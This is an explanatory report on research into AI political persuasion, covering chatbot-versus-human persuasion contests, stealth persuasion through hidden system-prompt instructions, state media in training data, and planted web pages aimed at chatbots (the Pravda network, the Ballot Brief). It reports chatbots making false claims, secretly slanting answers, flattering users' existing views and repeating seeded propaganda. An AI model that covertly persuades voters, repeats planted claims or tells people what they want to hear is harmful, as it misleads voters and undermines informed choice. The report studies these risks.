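| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50 percent more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which chance could explain. Among participants who initially opposed the position they discussed, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with human persuaders, depending on the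 group.

The AI normally wrote 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference in persuasiveness was zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The AI also made fewer claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by a smaller amount.

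Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI was more persuasive because it delivered more information. The number of claims closely predicted persuasion across the groups they compared. But the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI while making roughly five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many, so they must have had some other advantage. The limits on the AI also changed its speed, length and number of claims together, which makes it hard to say which mattered most.

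The rules probably handicapped the humans as well. The humans could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a real campaigner could. They also talked only with strangers and only in writing, so we can infer little from the contest about how persuasive a friend's advice or a doorstep conversation would be.

In a final experiment, the AI and canvassers from the same company asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The company had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked with canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more. The result shows that a chatbot can change what people do as well as what they say, though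 very little money was at stake.

Most of these gains disappeared with time. In September 2026, the researchers questioned participants from the opinion experiments again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When people who had heard the charity appeals received a new bonus after four and a half months, neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' detectably changed how much they gave. A single conversation held long before an election would therefore do little for a campaign. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of regular conversations over several months would add up.

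### Which models persuade most

Language models from different companies differ in how well they persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for immigrants in the country illegally.

On immigration, some participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds instead of chatting. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. This comparison is fairer than one between chatbots and advertisements from older studies, because both groups took the same survey at the same time. But it still compares a brief video with a conversation in which the bot typically wrote more than 600 words. A technical fault left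 the minimum-wage video blank, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier experiment for that issue.

The presidential advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved vote intention by 0.7 points, and the video's own effect was many times larger. Much of the apparent persuasiveness of chatbots in these experiments may therefore come from the subject, because people change their minds about a policy far more easily than about a presidential candidate, regardless of who or what is persuading them.

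In the second experiment, from November 2025, each bot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the positions of 18.7 percent of people, after subtracting changes in the comparison group. The figure was 15.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, 14.7 percent for Google's Gemini 3 and 11.8 percent for xAI's Grok 4. The margins of error overlap, but Claude models came first and Grok models last in the overall ranking of both experiments. The bots almost never refused to take part, and the researchers recorded only one refusal in the second experiment, when Claude set out both sides of the argument instead.

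Chen and colleagues also tested the information prompt from the *Science* study and found that it did not increase persuasion overall. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Conversations with more named sources and statistics were no more persuasive than others. Opinions changed more in conversations where the bot suggested a practical step, such as calling a state representative, and less in those where it bluntly rebutted the person. These patterns do not show what caused the change, because a bot may have suggested practical steps mainly to people who were already changing their minds.

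This is the best evidence against a simple rule that more facts make a chatbot more persuasive. The two sets of results may be compatible, because newer models give plenty of facts without being asked, and telling them to give more could displace whatever else made them persuasive. The 2026 contest used the information prompt with every model in its opinion experiments, so it cannot show whether some models would have been more persuasive without it.

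### When persuasion by facts is manipulation

A chatbot that persuades with factual claims can still manipulate people, if only because many of the claims are false. In the contest with human experts, participants were hardly more likely to think a persuader had made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate, and false claims made them feel they had learned something just as true ones did. A voter who changes her mind because of an invented statistic has been misled, even if nobody meant to mislead her. Whoever deploys the chatbot may not have intended any particular falsehood, but can hardly claim ignorance now that research has shown that the most persuasive settings produce more false claims.

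Even if every false claim were removed, bots could still mislead voters. In the Massachusetts experiment, the bots' messages had a median accuracy score of 90 out of 100, and those for and against the measure were about equally accurate. Yet they left similar voters almost 23 points apart on the measure. The full evidence on psychedelics cannot have supported both shifts, so at least some voters must have moved away from the view that a balanced account would have given them. Each bot shifted opinions mainly by choosing which facts to mention.

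Breakey accepts such selection of facts from an open advocate, and the people in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the bot was meant to persuade them. The same selection would fail Breakey's sunlight test if it came from a chatbot whose operator had secretly instructed it to favour a candidate.

The AI's speed raises a separate problem, because nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. People may weigh each claim and find some convincing, much as they would with a well-informed friend, or they may merely notice that the AI has a lot to say and conclude that it must be right, without judging the claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish these explanations. Psychologists have found that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, yet the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect over the following months as the human persuaders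 did. This is some evidence that people had thought about what the AI told them, though they may have thought just as carefully about its false claims.

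## Whether AI persuasion reaches voters and changes what they do

In most experiments on political chatbots, researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot and then ask their opinions. These experiments don't show whether the conversations change what people do in elections. They also don't show whether many people would have such conversations outside a study, since most people use chatbots for other purposes.

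### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured participants' actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs. A control group talked about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

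Everyone then had the chance to sign by entering their name and email address on a petition page and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, most of the models had new instructions that drew on research into what makes people act, and the increase was 19.7 points.

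In the first experiment, the conversations also led people to give the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus. When the researchers offered to take the money participants had raised and send it to a different charity, people who had talked with the persuasive models were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original organisation.

The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and eight persuasive strategies in the second. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed detectably from zero. With so few versions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

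Prompting the model to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, as in earlier experiments. But it was the worst of the eight at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Prompting the model to help the person plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting it combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Even the worst strategy had a large effect, so the choice of strategy mattered less for signing than for opinion.

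Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. This probably explains why the effects on opinion and signing differed. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, a chatbot might get 15 supporters to sign who otherwise would not have, raising signing by 15 percentage points even if nobody's opinion changed. Another chatbot might raise support by 15 points without adding any signatures if it won over 15 opponents but none of them cared enough to give an email address.

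A campaign could therefore gain from talking to people who already agree with it, who are also the most likely to answer its messages. But voting takes more effort than signing a petition and usually happens days or weeks after the conversation. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' American experiment only slightly raised supporters' stated chance of voting. The petition experiments show that a chatbot can prompt an easy political act within minutes, but they are weaker evidence that it could raise turnout.

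### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, so it would not need to find people willing to discuss politics. It could change the system prompt so that the chatbot favoured a policy whenever a related subject came up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of stealth persuasion in a field experiment.

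Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot service with web search, file uploads and voice conversations, and recruited users by emailing registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began, for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would get to know and trust it. Those who already used another chatbot could carry over their preferences from it.

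In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. A stealth group of 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). A control group of 1,106 used the chatbot without the instruction. The other 632 also used it without the instruction, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

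Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot could raise basic income only if the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and then at most once, in a sentence or two. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money.

The researchers expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter the subject of basic income. After five weeks only a third had, even though participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. They then added an economic news story to a daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention basic income at least once. It came up in about 3.4 percent of their conversations.

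The table compares people who received each form of persuasion with a group that did not. Positive numbers for opinion mean movement towards the side the chatbot argued for.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on basic income (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
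| Feeling that the chatbot was biased (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The stealth effect on opinion was barely statistically significant by the test the researchers had planned, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew during the experiment.

### Why low exposure is only part of the explanation

Many people in the stealth group never received the message, which reduced the average effect. The chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side, so Velez and colleagues estimated the reduction by counting only conversations in which it argued that side. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points.

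If each of those people had moved as far as people did after one overt conversation, the group's average shift would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The actual shift was 0.034 SD, less than a fifth of that. Assuming that the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the average effect on the people the argument reached was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. Low exposure therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and something else cut it by a further factor of five.

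The main reason is probably that a passing remark is a weak argument. In a typical stealth conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in an overt one. People in the stealth conversations had also asked about something else, so they had less reason to think about the policy.

Forgetting also explains some of the difference. The final survey measured opinions immediately after the overt conversation, whereas a stealth argument might have come weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation where basic income could naturally come up in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those the argument reached was 0.14 SD. That is about twice the overall figure but still well below 0.36. This estimate is less reliable than the main result because it depends on what people chose to talk about.

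More exposure did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but their opinions shifted by similar amounts. Both averages are small, so the comparison can't show what effect dozens of mentions would have.

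The models themselves were persuasive in a separate survey experiment, where one overt conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

Secrecy was not the main weakness either. In a pilot on the same service, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. Half unknowingly used one instructed to stress social media's benefits for mental health, and the other half used one instructed to give both sides. The hidden slant moved opinions by 0.17 SD, of which 0.10 SD remained after three weeks and little after nine. A secretly slanted chatbot can therefore change minds when the conversation is about the subject it slants. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is in much the same position as the pilot's participants.

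### Noticing the bias

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this gives companies a commercial reason to avoid stealth persuasion, since a chatbot that pushed harder would persuade more people but also be easier to detect. One crude attempt was highly visible in May 2025, when the Grok chatbot began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball.

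A company may lose little business if its chatbot's persuasion stays subtle. The differences in people's ratings of the chatbot were less than 0.15 points on five-point scales. The stealth group did not trust the chatbot measurably less than others did or send it measurably fewer messages, although the payments encouraged everyone to keep using it.

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions move easily, paid people to chat and added prompts to talk about the economy. Voters in a presidential election would have firmer opinions. But participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

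A determined company could also do more than the researchers did by training the model to persuade instead of relying on a system prompt, steering users towards biased sources, or slanting answers on many subjects in the same political direction. It could keep this up for years with users who had come to rely on its chatbot. The experiment tested one restrained instruction for eight weeks, and the researchers cancelled a later survey because the initial effect was so small. The results give good reason to doubt that occasional hidden remarks can transform public opinion, but much less reason to dismiss the danger of slanted answers to political questions.

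### The arithmetic of reach and cost

The effect of persuasion on an election is its average effect on the people it reaches multiplied by the share of voters it reaches. Suppose a conversation raises a candidate's vote share by 10 percentage points among the people who have it, but only 2 percent of voters do. The candidate's total share rises by 0.2 points, or 2,000 votes in an electorate of one million. If 60 percent of the effect fades before election day, 800 of those votes remain. A rival with an equally persuasive chatbot and an equally large audience could cancel out that gain.

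Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what it would cost a campaign to buy a larger audience. They started from survey experiments, published in a journal in 2026, in which the Claude models of the time were about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a campaign advertisement. In one experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points a month later.

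They then spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit people to talk to the chatbot. This produced 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. At an effect of 5 points, a campaign needs 20 conversations, or $74, to persuade one person. The table compares this with two other ways to recruit people and with YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

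| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

Chatbots look cheaper here largely because of an assumption about advertisements. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. They used the lowest, because field experiments usually find very small effects, but did not reduce the chatbot's survey effect. With the median answer, the advertisement's effect would be 0.7 points and it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot estimates. If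 conversations worked half as well outside surveys as in them, the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would double.

The figures also count a changed opinion about a policy as if it were a changed vote, although votes for candidates are harder to change. The figures are therefore a poor guide to whether a campaign should buy conversations or advertisements. More persuasive models would reduce the cost per changed mind, but campaigns would still have to get people to start talking to the models.

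Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement that offered money, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, on the researchers' generous assumptions, 57,000 votes. The survey panel had about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 votes. These totals could decide a very close race if the voters lived in the right places, but they are tiny shares of the national vote.

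### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections mainly tried to start conversations with voters by text message. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reported for NPR that a person usually writes the first message and an AI takes over if the recipient replies. Convos, one of the companies that sell the service, trains its models on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). Voters can text the same number again at any time before the election.

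Marty Santalucia, a partner at another of these companies, Vector Political, told Javaid that 5 to 10 percent of recipients respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. That means 0.5 to 2 percent of recipients have long conversations. By July, his company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, roughly one for every 100 texts. Santalucia sells the service, so his numbers are unlikely to understate interest in it.

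Voters' irritation with political texts may keep the audience small. A woman in Cleveland who got up to five a day told Javaid that she could not tell who was sending them, and that a personalised AI reply would not help. Jessica Alter, who helps Democratic campaigns with digital marketing, thinks overuse has made political texting less effective and that AI shouldn't be used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

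Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters. He saw it as another way to make them feel that someone was listening. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that campaign chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, but that only some try to persuade voters. A campaign can use those records to choose its messages even if the conversations change nobody's mind.

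AI can also help campaigns persuade people who never talk to it. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), some Republican campaigns used a service called Aaru to simulate groups of voters and predict their response to advertisements. If the predictions are accurate, a campaign could choose better advertisements to show millions of people without paying for large survey experiments. It also wouldn't need to find voters willing to talk to an AI.

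### Voters who start the conversation

Voters also asked general-purpose chatbots about politics without a campaign having to recruit them. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21 percent of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes an earlier survey of 1,892 people, conducted in May, in which 15 percent said they were likely to use an AI chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68 percent for news articles and 62 percent for conversations with friends, family or colleagues.

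Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* reported that, in a March poll of 1,000 adults, 63 percent were uncomfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate and about 56 percent never used one to learn about politics.

A very small share of people's conversations with chatbots concerned elections. Velez and colleagues report Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. A broader category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75 percent. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that people wanted information more than recommendations, and sought more of it near elections.

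These shares are compatible with the AP-NORC result because they count conversations, not people. If every user has 40 conversations in a month and one user in five asks about the election in one of them, 0.5 percent of conversations concern the election, but 20 percent of users have asked about it. Low shares of conversations therefore don't prove that a chatbot company could reach only a few voters.

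Some of those voters relied heavily on the chatbot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Others told NPR they used chatbots for less prominent races, which had little news coverage. Campaign experiments suggest that voters are easier to persuade in such races than in presidential ones, because they know less about the candidates. A biased or mistaken chatbot answer might therefore have its largest effect in races that few researchers or journalists follow.

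A chatbot can also strengthen an opinion a voter already holds. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that supports the user's preference, leaving the user more confident without having learned much. Johnson described ChatGPT as "a people pleaser". Such conversations would add few votes for either side but could make voters harder to persuade later.

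### The case for alarm and the case against panic

People who are alarmed about AI persuasion worry particularly that anyone can use it cheaply. The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) warns that anyone who wants to spread an ideology or create unrest could use a commercial model or an even cheaper open one. In *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik similarly argues that a chatbot can work at any hour and in any language, and needs only to produce large numbers of plausible claims. If they are right, AI that is no more persuasive than a good canvasser could still be dangerous, because a small group could afford far more conversations.

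The experiments support part of this argument, since they show that AI conversations are cheap to run and change both opinions and simple acts. But attracting people costs much more than running the conversations. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents to run each conversation and more than $3.60 to attract each person. A small group with a persuasive model would face the same expense, unless it could put its arguments into an app or social media feed that people already used.

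Felix Simon, who researches AI and news, has argued against panic in two essays for Transformer, a publication about AI. Velez and colleagues cite one, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (September 2026), when they write that everyday use of AI may offer few opportunities for persuasion. In the other, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon writes that the scenario in which AI persuasion skews elections "isn't even close". He thinks AI is more likely to damage democracy by gradually eroding trust in institutions.

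Another reply to the alarm is that persuasion can improve people's opinions. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is hopeful because models persuade best with facts and evidence. He acknowledges that rival groups may look for convenient facts or invent them, but doubts that this would make facts worthless. His optimism depends on people hearing both sides and being able to check the claims. But the most persuasive chatbots in earlier experiments made more false claims, and opponents have no chance to correct claims made in a private conversation.

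Simon's argument about elections fits the evidence from 2026 better than the alarming forecasts do. Campaign chatbots held few conversations, and hidden remarks in an everyday chatbot barely changed opinions, even when researchers created opportunities for the chatbot to make them. There is much less evidence on institutional trust, because these experiments mostly measured opinions on policies and candidates. Trust in the chatbot itself did not measurably fall among participants exposed to the hidden remarks.

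His case is weaker for voters who bring their own political questions to a chatbot. Whoever controls the chatbot doesn't have to find a way to reach them, and the social media pilot suggests that a hidden slant can influence people in such conversations. More people may ask these questions as they come to use chatbots for other things. Competition offers some protection, since Americans who notice a bias can switch to another company's chatbot. That protection would be weaker under a government that allowed only chatbots that favoured it, because users who noticed the bias could not switch to a chatbot without it.

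## What shapes the political answers that language models give

A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate usually can't tell where the answer came from. The answer depends on the text the model learned from, any web pages the chatbot looks up, and the instructions of the company that runs it. Governments, campaigns and owners can try to influence each of these.

### State media in the training data

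Language models learn by predicting the next word in large collections of text, much of it copied from the public web. A government that fills the web with its own articles and suppresses criticism therefore changes what models learn, even if it has never considered AI. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that looked for this influence. Five concern state-coordinated media in China, meaning news text that the government has scripted or curated, whichever outlet publishes it.

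CulturaX, an open collection of training text, contains nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents. The researchers compared these with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. A document counted as a match if its similarity to a state article, measured by shared five-word sequences, was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them involved copying.

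About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites. The rest came from pages that had picked up the state's wording, so a developer could not remove that wording just by blocking official websites.

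The matches outnumbered documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio somewhat understates Wikipedia's presence, because it compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. Searching for copied Wikipedia text in the same way gave a ratio of 12 to 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state-coordinated media in their models' output. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The training data therefore probably included the phrases, but this doesn't show that they changed the models' answers to political questions.

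The third study tested that on Llama 2, an open model trained on very little Chinese text. Waight and colleagues trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news about similar subjects, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared the answers with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would have meant no change. Training on the other two sets of documents shifted the answers in the same direction, but less.

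The researchers asked the original model and the two versions trained on 64,000 documents whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages answered that it is. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

This is the only one of the six studies that shows cause and effect, because the versions of Llama 2 differed only in the documents the researchers had added. It shows less about how strong the effect is in commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on the state articles last, and later documents tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. The articles also probably made up a much larger share of its Chinese training data than they would in a commercial model.

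### Asking the same question in two languages

Models draw most heavily on text in the language of the question. If Chinese state media has influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing the language of each question. They chose the answer to the question in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus judged pairs of their own answers, the figures were 84.0 and 88.2 percent. When the same two models judged answers from the smaller GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet, the figures were 72.6 and 68.8 percent. Correcting the AI judgements against a sample of human ones changed the results very little.

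These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable to the government, not by how much, so a chatbot whose Chinese answers were all only slightly more favourable would score 100 percent.

The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The sixth extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its own language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

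The last three studies show only correlation, so other explanations need to be ruled out. A general tendency for models to be more positive in Chinese doesn't seem to explain the result, because on questions unrelated to China, the research assistants chose the Chinese answer 52.8 percent of the time, which is within the range expected by chance. The assistants' reaction to the language can't explain it either, because they read both answers in the same language after translation.

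A harder objection is that people who write in Chinese may like China more, whatever their government does. The third study partly supports this, since ordinary web pages also made Llama more favourable, but scripted news had a larger effect. If national pride were the explanation, answers in Danish or Norwegian should also be more favourable to those countries' governments. In the countries with the freest press, however, the models were about as favourable in the local language as in English, or slightly less so.

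Countries with an unfree press may also have languages in which models have little training text and write poorly. To check this, Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the link with press freedom disappeared. State control of the media remains the best single explanation, but it includes both censorship and propaganda, and comparing countries can't separate the two. The researchers have no evidence that governments set out to influence the models.

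Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, concludes that investments in state media are "paying dividends in the age of AI". The six studies measured what models write, not whether readers believe it. There is some reason to expect that readers would, because people who distrust a state broadcaster can discount its reports when they see its logo, but a chatbot can repeat the same claims without showing who first made them.

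### Planted pages and the Pravda network

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The software finds pages related to the question and gives their text to the model, which uses it to write a reply. A new page can therefore affect answers without the company training another model, and its influence can end just as quickly if the search stops finding it.

The most disputed example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Nukta reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims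 in 33 percent of answers. NewsGuard argued, as quoted by Meduza (2025), that the network was trying to influence chatbots' answers rather than target human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming.

*LLMs grooming or data voids*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found much less of a problem. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site. Only four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim, although about a third of the others presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for not separating answers that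 repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

The researchers attribute the chatbots' citations of Pravda sites to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. Ten of the 13 questions were on narrow subjects, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. All 34 citations came in the 320 answers to these questions, so the chatbots cited Pravda sites in about 11 percent of them. The other three questions were about false claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited a Pravda site.

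These findings are compatible with deliberate seeding. Reliable outlets rarely report on an event that never happened, so a network that invents a detailed story can create the data void itself. Lawfare reports NewsGuard's view that some false claims reach chatbots by accident, after many fringe sites have repeated them, while the Pravda network targets chatbots on purpose. The audit can't establish the network's intent, but it gives good reason to think that few people see the network's claims in chatbot answers, because few people ask such narrow questions.

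Ordinary questions about American elections can also lack good sources. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes the Ballot Brief, a website that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. In tests by the Washington Post in autumn 2026, ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of answers about the election and Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. These results show that one person can become a major source for chatbots that millions of people use, though they don't show that the site's information was wrong or that it changed anyone's vote.

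Israel, a much richer client, has had less visible success. It has paid the firm of Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, $9 million for a campaign that includes nine websites written for AI systems to find. Parscale's team told Axios that popular chatbots were using the sites, but the team declined to publish data (*Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, 2026). When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in wording taken from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. News outlets cover Israel constantly, so the nine new websites face far more competition than a voter guide does in a little-known local race.

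### Candidates who write for chatbots

In spring 2026, few American campaigns were trying to influence chatbots. NOTUS, a Washington news site, interviewed more than a dozen political strategists and reported that only a few groups had said publicly they were trying. One of them, the liberal group American Bridge, had begun publishing its research on Republican candidates' weaknesses in a form that chatbots could easily search. "Nobody has written that playbook yet on the LLM stuff," its president, Pat Dennis, said.

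Some candidates found that a small change was enough to alter what chatbots said about them. Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature, discovered that chatbots gave little information about him and none about his focus on small businesses. According to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), he published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbots' answers later connected his personal history to his policies.

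Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, built a tool called CampSight that tests chatbots' answers every day and recommends what campaigns should publish. Its chief technology officer, Jordan Haines, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots tell voters about them. He has a product to promote, and a larger study suggests his claim is too strong for prominent races.

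*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 close races for Congress and governor. Campaign websites supplied 4.6 percent of the citations, compared with 17 percent for local and regional news and 10.8 percent for national news. Haines could still be right about candidates like Lloyd, whom journalists hardly cover.

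Clear writing also seems to help in a prominent race. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study commissioned by Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. In Georgia's Senate race, chatbots repeatedly cited Democrat Jon Ossoff's detailed, clearly labelled policy pages, giving him an advantage over his Republican opponent, Mike Collins. On the economy, however, the chatbots described the Republican message more coherently, which the study attributed to the party's greater consistency. Waight and colleagues similarly expect institutions to influence models most when they produce a lot of text and repeat their main ideas in the same words.

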